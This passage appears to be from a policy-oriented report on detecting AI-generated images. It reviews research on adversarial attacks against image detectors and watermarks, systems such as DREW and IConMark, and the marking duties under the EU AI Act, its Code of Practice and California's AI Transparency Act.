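Mavali, Ricker and colleagues studied attacks on detectors directly in *Adversarial Robustness of AI-Generated Image Detectors in the Real World* (2024), which they have since extended to newer generators. They tested four leading research detectors on images from nine diffusion models, images from OpenAI's GPT-4o, and a collection of AI images that people had failed to tell from photographs. The attackers had no access to the detectors' internal workings, so they prepared their alterations on substitute models, much as Saberi and colleagues did against the stronger watermarks.

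The detectors had an average AUROC of 0.875 on clean images. Mavali and colleagues then shrank and compressed the images, as social media platforms do, and at the harsher of two settings they also added blur and noise. This processing could lower the average to 0.666 without any attacker involved.

The strongest attack, which changed no pixel value by more than 8 brightness levels out of 255, reduced the average to about zero. As in the TreeRing test, the attack altered real images as well as fakes, so the figure overstates what someone who only wants to hide a fake could achieve. After heavy degradation, the average for the attacked images was still only 0.282, so ordinary compression does not reliably remove the alterations.

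Commercial detectors may resist attacks better than research detectors. Mavali and colleagues also attacked Hive, a widely used paid service, and its AUROC fell from 0.989 to 0.766. The company confirmed the results. Hive still scored well above the research detectors under attack, but a detector with an AUROC of 0.766 would still make many errors at any threshold.

The study also tested a defence that bears on Theorem 2. The researchers replaced the part of the detector that produces features with a version trained to resist small alterations, and the AUROC under the strongest attack rose from 0 to 0.757. Changing the features can evidently make a detector much harder to fool, as the theorem allows, but 0.757 is still lower than the original detectors scored on clean images.

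A detector with good average scores can still make damaging mistakes about individual pictures. NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, reports that Hive gave a genuine video of the Israeli prime minister Benjamin Netanyahu in a café a 96.9 percent likelihood of being AI-generated. Some social media users then presented the rating as proof that Netanyahu had been killed. Other images and videos from the same café confirmed that the clip was authentic. NewsGuard thinks a filter or light edit that slightly blurred the background probably misled the detector.

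Three of the five detection tools in NewsGuard's audit also frequently flagged real images as AI-generated, according to IDMO's *Audit*, a summary from an Italian group that monitors disinformation. For someone checking the news, such false alarms may matter more than missed fakes, because most pictures are real. Besides AUROC, Mavali and colleagues report how many fakes each detector catches when it wrongly flags 5 percent of real images. If one picture in a hundred is AI-made, even a detector that caught every fake at that setting would wrongly flag about five real pictures for each fake. At the 0.1 percent false-alarm rate that DeepMind used to test SynthID, it would wrongly flag about one real picture for every ten fakes.

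### Classifiers compared with watermarks

Guo, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *AI-generated Image Detection*, compared five classifier-based detectors, including Hive, with four watermark detectors under the same conditions on four collections of images. They generated the AI images from captions of the real ones so that a picture's subject would not reveal its origin. They applied eight ordinary alterations, such as compression, blur and brightness changes, and three kinds of deliberate attack, which aimed both to pass AI images off as real and to make real ones look AI-made.

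The watermark detectors did better than the classifiers in every setting, whether the images were untouched, altered in ordinary ways or attacked. Their accuracy also varied little across image collections, while the classifiers' accuracy varied a lot. The most robust watermark detector was about a hundred times faster than the most robust classifier. Guo and colleagues recommend watermarks wherever both methods are available.

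Their tests favour watermarks. None of the eleven alterations regenerates the image with a diffusion model, the kind of attack that damaged watermarks most in the *WARP* benchmark. Two of the four watermark detectors also use StegaStamp, whose mark is unusually strong. The result is good evidence that watermarks survive everyday editing better than classifiers do, but weaker evidence that they would also do better against an attacker who regenerates the image.

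In some of the deliberate attacks, the attacker sends the detector many versions of an image and uses the answers to adjust the next one. Access rules can slow this down for either kind of detector. Google, for example, limits Gemini users to about ten image checks a day. Such limits do not stop the attacks by Mavali and colleagues that rely entirely on substitute models, because the attacker can prepare the altered image before the real detector sees it.

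The comparison also assumes that every AI-generated image carries a watermark. Anyone who runs an open model on their own computer can leave the watermark out, and for those images a classifier may be the only automatic test, even though it is the less accurate method.

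## What the results mean for provenance rules

Soheil Feizi described the 2023 results to reporters in stronger terms than he and his co-authors had used in the paper, where they concluded that a robust watermark is challenging "but not necessarily impossible". "We broke all of them," he told WIRED, in an article that the AI institute TRAILS reposted as *Researchers Tested AI Watermarks—and Broke All of Them*. Of low-perturbation watermarks he said, "There's no hope." In Tech Brew's *Is trying to watermark AI images a losing battle?*, he said that reliable low-perturbation methods would not be possible even in the future, and that an unreliable watermark "actually provides zero information".

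The experiments support his verdict on the four faint watermarks the team tested. The theorem does not support "even in the future", because its lower bound is close to zero at the main noise setting for watermarks of the size the team measured. Both articles also described high-perturbation watermarks as visible, which is true of StegaStamp but not of TreeRing.

WIRED also quoted two people with a commercial interest in the question. Ben Colman, whose company Reality Defender sells AI detection, said that people can easily fake, remove or ignore watermarks. Bars Juhasz, a co-founder of Undetectable, which helps customers evade AI detectors, said that companies like his could already offer quick watermark removal. If so, an attacker needs a little money but not much skill. Hany Farid, a professor at Berkeley, agreed that watermarks are open to attack but expected robust ones to be "part of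 the solution", alongside other techniques.

The most useful objection came from Yuxin Wen, John Kirchenbauer, Jonas Geiping and Tom Goldstein, who designed TreeRing, one of the watermarks the Maryland team had attacked. According to WIRED, they took the study as a reason to rethink what people expect of watermarks rather than give them up. Goldstein said that sophisticated actors will always evade detection and that it is fine to have a system that "can only detect some things".

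A made-up example shows how far the objection holds. Suppose a platform receives 1,000 photographs and 1,000 AI images that were watermarked when they were generated. Users post 900 of the AI images without trying to remove the watermark, and the detector finds 99 percent of those marks. Other users purify the remaining 100, and the detector finds none of their marks. It also wrongly flags one photograph. Of the 892 images it flags, 891 are AI-made. Of the 1,108 it doesn't flag, about 10 percent are AI-made, compared with half of all the images before the check. The lack of a detected watermark therefore still provides a lot of information, but 100 of the 109 AI images the detector misses were deliberately purified.

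Goldstein's argument therefore works well for a platform that sorts everything it receives. Feizi's works better for a single disputed picture, whose maker may have had good reason to remove or forge a mark. None of the experts estimated how many harmful fakes come from people who do this, and the attacks in the paper show only what an attacker can do. Some people who make fakes clearly don't remove the mark, since the McConnell hoax image still had its SynthID mark after spreading across several platforms.

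### The 2024 workshop paper

Saberi and Feizi addressed the policy question in *Securing the Future of GenAI* (Christodorescu, Craven and colleagues, 2024), which summarises a workshop that Google, Stanford and the University of Wisconsin–Madison organised in October 2023. The paper has 14 authors from universities, Google and US defence agencies, so its positions may not match Saberi's own on every point.

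The group wrote that no existing watermark works in all circumstances against a powerful adversary. When a detector may wrongly flag only 1 percent of unmarked content, they added, reliability falls significantly even under cheap alterations that aren't designed to defeat the watermark. They did not rule out reliable schemes in the future, and they listed uses that current ones might already serve:

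- Low-stakes tasks, such as discouraging people from copying personal photographs or keeping AI output out of training data.
- Settings that restrict the attacker. If flipping an image defeats a watermark, for example, the watermark may still protect a scanned document, because a mirror-image document is of little use.
- Proof of origin or ownership. The owner wants the mark to stay, so removal is not a concern and only forgery matters.

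Proof of origin involves marking authentic content instead of AI-generated content, so a missing mark is the warning sign. The group pointed to watermarks that are added with a secret key and checked with a public key, which they described as provably secure against spoofing.

Christodorescu and colleagues were more hopeful about detectors that need no watermark than Saberi's classifier theorem might suggest. They described an experiment by the US defence research agency DARPA and the chip company NVIDIA, in which researchers detected images from StyleGAN3, a new generator, with an AUROC above 0.99 despite having none of its images to train on. NVIDIA then held back the generator until the detectors were ready and released both on the same day. The result shows that a classifier can work on images from an unfamiliar generator. But the group reported no attempt to fool those detectors, and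 few developers delay a release for the sake of detection.

Under the heading "Unachievable Regulatory Mandates", Saberi and his co-authors ask legislators to take account of how good watermarks are for each medium. This is milder than the heading, and they name no duty that a company could not meet. They also suggest that lawmakers consider legal consequences for people who try to remove watermarks, because existing rules mostly covered companies that provide AI services. Such a law would be easier to enforce against a business that advertises removal than against an anonymous user, because no one can tell from an image without a watermark whether it ever had one.

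### DREW and IConMark

Saberi's next projects treated the watermark as one part of a larger system. In *DREW* (2024), Saberi, Sadasivan and colleagues studied how an organisation that keeps a database of its images can tell whether a new picture is an edited copy of one of them. The usual method compares the new picture's features with those of every stored image and picks the closest match. Its accuracy falls as the database grows, because more stored images resemble the new one. Watermarking each image with its own identification number would avoid the search, but with billions of images, a 100-bit watermark has too few spare bits to correct errors.

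DREW puts less information in the mark. It divides the database at random into 1,024 groups and gives each group a 10-bit number. An error-correcting code expands that number to 100 bits, so a decoder can recover it even if editing has flipped some of them. Every image in the group carries the 100-bit code as a watermark. When somebody submits a picture, the system reads the mark and searches only the matching group. If the mark is too damaged to trust, the system searches the whole database, as it would without a watermark.

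The smaller search helps when the right image ranks near the top but not first. Suppose ordinary search puts the correct image first 80 percent of the time and in the top ten 95 percent of the time. A wrong image that outranks it has only a 1-in-1,024 chance of being in the same group, so a readable mark removes nearly all of these wrong images from the search. Accuracy could rise from 80 percent to almost 95 percent. Accuracy falls only if the system accepts a mark that points to the wrong group, which happened rarely in the team's tests. An attacker could try to cause that error by replacing the mark with one from another group.

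Saberi and colleagues report gains in accuracy of up to 40 percent for some image collections and edits. In their detailed results, which cover three of the six collections, the largest gain was about 24 percentage points, with accuracy on heavily cropped art images rising from 75.2 to 99.1 percent. There was no gain after diffusion purification, because it destroyed TrustMark, the watermark the team mainly used. The full search still found the right original for 76.5 percent of the purified art images and 97.2 percent of the purified ImageNet photographs at t = 0.2. A database can therefore identify many images whose watermark an attacker has erased, if someone stored a record of the original.

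*IConMark* (Sadasivan, Saberi and Feizi, 2025) tries to make the watermark part of the scene. The system keeps a private list of 100 distinctive objects, such as a yellow hot air balloon or a stack of old red suitcases. A language model picks nine that might suit the user's request and adds them to the prompt. To check an image, a vision model answers a yes-or-no question about each of the 100 objects, and the system reports a watermark if it finds enough of them. A person with the list could also check the image by eye.

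The team generated images from captions in MS-COCO, a standard research collection, and tested them untouched and after four kinds of alteration. IConMark's average AUROC was 0.958, compared with 0.803 for StegaStamp. Nearly all of that lead came from geometric edits. StegaStamp fell to about chance level when the team rotated and cropped images or warped their perspective, while IConMark stayed above 0.95. The two scored almost the same after the team regenerated the images with a diffusion model.

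On untouched images, IConMark did worse than the ordinary watermarks, which scored a perfect 1.00. At a false-positive rate of 1 percent, it detected 76 percent of marked images made from MS-COCO captions but only 18 percent of those made from a harder set of prompts. Real scenes also contain clouds and street signs, so a few matching objects are weak evidence of a watermark. Sadasivan and colleagues acknowledge that the method may not suit people with very specific requests, such as someone who wants a picture of an empty beach without nine added objects. They did not test forgery or painting the objects out. The most accurate version combined IConMark with StegaStamp, flagging an image if either detector did, and averaged 0.981.

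### The European Union's marking duty

EU lawmakers also expect several methods to work together. Article 50(2) of the AI Act requires providers of generative AI systems to mark their output in a machine-readable form and make it detectable as AI-generated or manipulated. Their methods must be reliable, robust, effective and interoperable (able to work across different companies' systems). All four requirements apply only "as far as this is technically feasible", and providers may weigh cost, the type of content and the state of the art.

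The duty has applied to new systems since 2 August 2026. According to the law firm Lewis Silkin's summary, *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026), providers of systems already on the market had until 2 December to comply under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July.

Article 50 doesn't require more than one marking method. The European Commission's voluntary *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026), written by independent experts, requires signatories to mark images in at least two ways, with signed metadata and an imperceptible watermark, because no single technique yet meets all four legal requirements. Signatories may use one technique if they can prove that it performs at least as well. The code also makes an exception for some physical products whose output cannot leave the device.

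By 18 November 2026, 103 organisations had signed the section for providers, according to the European Commission (2026). They include Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Black Forest Labs, whose Flux model produced the images in the IConMark tests. Companies that don't sign are still bound by Article 50 and must show national authorities that their own measures are adequate, according to the Commission's policy page.

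Signed metadata is a record attached to the file, such as a statement that AI made the image and when. The provider signs the record and the content with a private key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. The check fails if anyone later changes the record or the content, and a forger cannot produce a valid signature without the private key. The code doesn't name a format, but the news industry standards body IPTC (2026) notes that only C2PA, a standard from a coalition of technology and media companies, meets its criteria.

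Metadata is hard to forge but easy to lose, since a screenshot or an upload to X removes it. A watermark survives screenshots but is easier to forge. Using both protects against accidental loss better than using either alone. It offers much less protection against a determined attacker, who can purify an image to remove the watermark and save it as a new file without the metadata.

### Which findings bear on which duties

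The duty to use an *imperceptible* watermark rules out StegaStamp in its tested form, but it doesn't limit providers to the faint marks that did worst in Saberi's tests. They can also use marks built into the generation process, which can change a picture substantially without any noticeable effect. The code encourages model developers to add watermarks at that stage, and newer tests support the advice, since several such marks held up much better against regeneration than marks added afterwards. But as the TreeRing results showed, they must also be hard for a stand-in classifier to learn.

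Saberi's removal experiments bear most directly on the code's robustness requirement. Marks must withstand ordinary processing, including compression, cropping, screenshots, and printing and scanning. Signatories must also assess how well their systems resist malicious copying, removal and regeneration, and purification is a regeneration attack. But the code sets no passing threshold, lets each company decide which attacks are plausible, and accepts internal tests until recognised benchmarks exist. A provider could probably comply even if purification erased its watermark, as long as it had run the assessment and could show that nothing better was available.

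The trade-off theorem would be a weak legal defence for such a provider, even though the law requires only what is technically feasible. The theorem leaves room for a far better decoder, so the provider would have to argue that nobody has built one yet, and that argument would fail once somebody did. The European Commission says on its questions-and-answers page about the code that it will review the text at least every two years, which is slow given that attacks and defences change within months.

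The spoofing attack bears on the duty of reliability, which covers how accurately a system separates its own output from other content. Signatories must test for false flags, and the code's robustness tests cover copied marks. Signed metadata gives limited help against spoofing, because a photograph with a forged watermark and no metadata looks the same to a checker as a real AI image that lost its metadata on a social network. An attacker may also be able to get a genuine watermark and a genuine signature without forging anything, by asking a generator to make a trivial edit to a real photograph. The code encourages companies to record what their system changed but doesn't require it. Such a record would expose the trivial edit while the metadata lasts, and might also help explain disputed labels like the ones Full Fact investigated.

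Signatories must also offer a free detection tool, with unlimited use for regulators, journalists, fact-checkers and researchers. The code encourages limits on how often other users can query the tool, which slows attackers who learn from its results. Those limits would not have stopped Saberi's main attacks, because purification and the stand-in classifiers work without querying the detector. By February 2027 signatories must also adopt a common way to find or query one another's watermark detectors. This duty is meant to make it easier to check a picture against many companies' tools, and the 2023 paper has no bearing on it.

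The evidence supports the code's treatment of classifiers better than its treatment of databases. The code makes classifier-based detection optional because its drafters did not consider it mature enough, and the attacks on such detectors support that judgment. Databases of past output, or of compact fingerprints of it, are also optional, and a signatory can't rely on them alone. Yet in the DREW experiments, database search was the method that kept working after purification. The drafters had good reasons for caution, including privacy, cost and scale. Under the code, companies that keep such records are to limit how long they hold them, so a picture that resurfaces years later may have no match.

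Some descriptions of the code overstate what it requires. Munch (2026), in *European Commission publishes Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, writes that signatories commit to making marks non-removable to the best of their abilities. The relevant measure is narrower and requires companies to try to preserve existing metadata, to forbid users to remove it intentionally, and not to sell or promote tools for getting around the marks. This partly meets the workshop group's proposal for rules on attackers, but terms of use bind only a provider's own customers, and a business that sells watermark removal has no reason to sign the code.

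### Images that never had a watermark

Saberi's watermark results don't apply to images that were never watermarked. For those images, the limit on classifiers is the relevant result. For open models, whose files anyone can download and alter, the code requires only that the documentation warn users against removing metadata. Leaving the watermark out takes less effort than purification and doesn't damage the picture. The human-rights organisation WITNESS (2026) named open models as one of four areas where the second draft of the code needed strengthening.

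California's AI Transparency Act, passed in 2024 and amended in 2025, deals with this gap differently. Its original duties resemble the European ones. Companies whose generators have more than a million monthly users must put a hidden disclosure in images, video and audio and provide a free detection tool. The disclosure must be permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove, as far as is technically feasible. This wording is more demanding than "robust", and Saberi's removal experiments suggest that the faint watermarks of 2023 would not have met it. The act doesn't require two layers of marking.

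The 2025 amendment extends the duties beyond the companies that run generators. Starting in January 2027, it will bar websites that host models for download from knowingly offering an image generator that adds no disclosure, and it will bar large social platforms from knowingly stripping provenance data. Makers of cameras and phones must later let owners attach provenance data to the photographs they take. The hosting rule could make unmarked generators harder to find, but it doesn't affect copies people already have or stop people from disabling the watermark on their own computers. The camera rule addresses forgery, because a photographer whose picture is wrongly flagged as AI-made could show a signed record made when it was taken.
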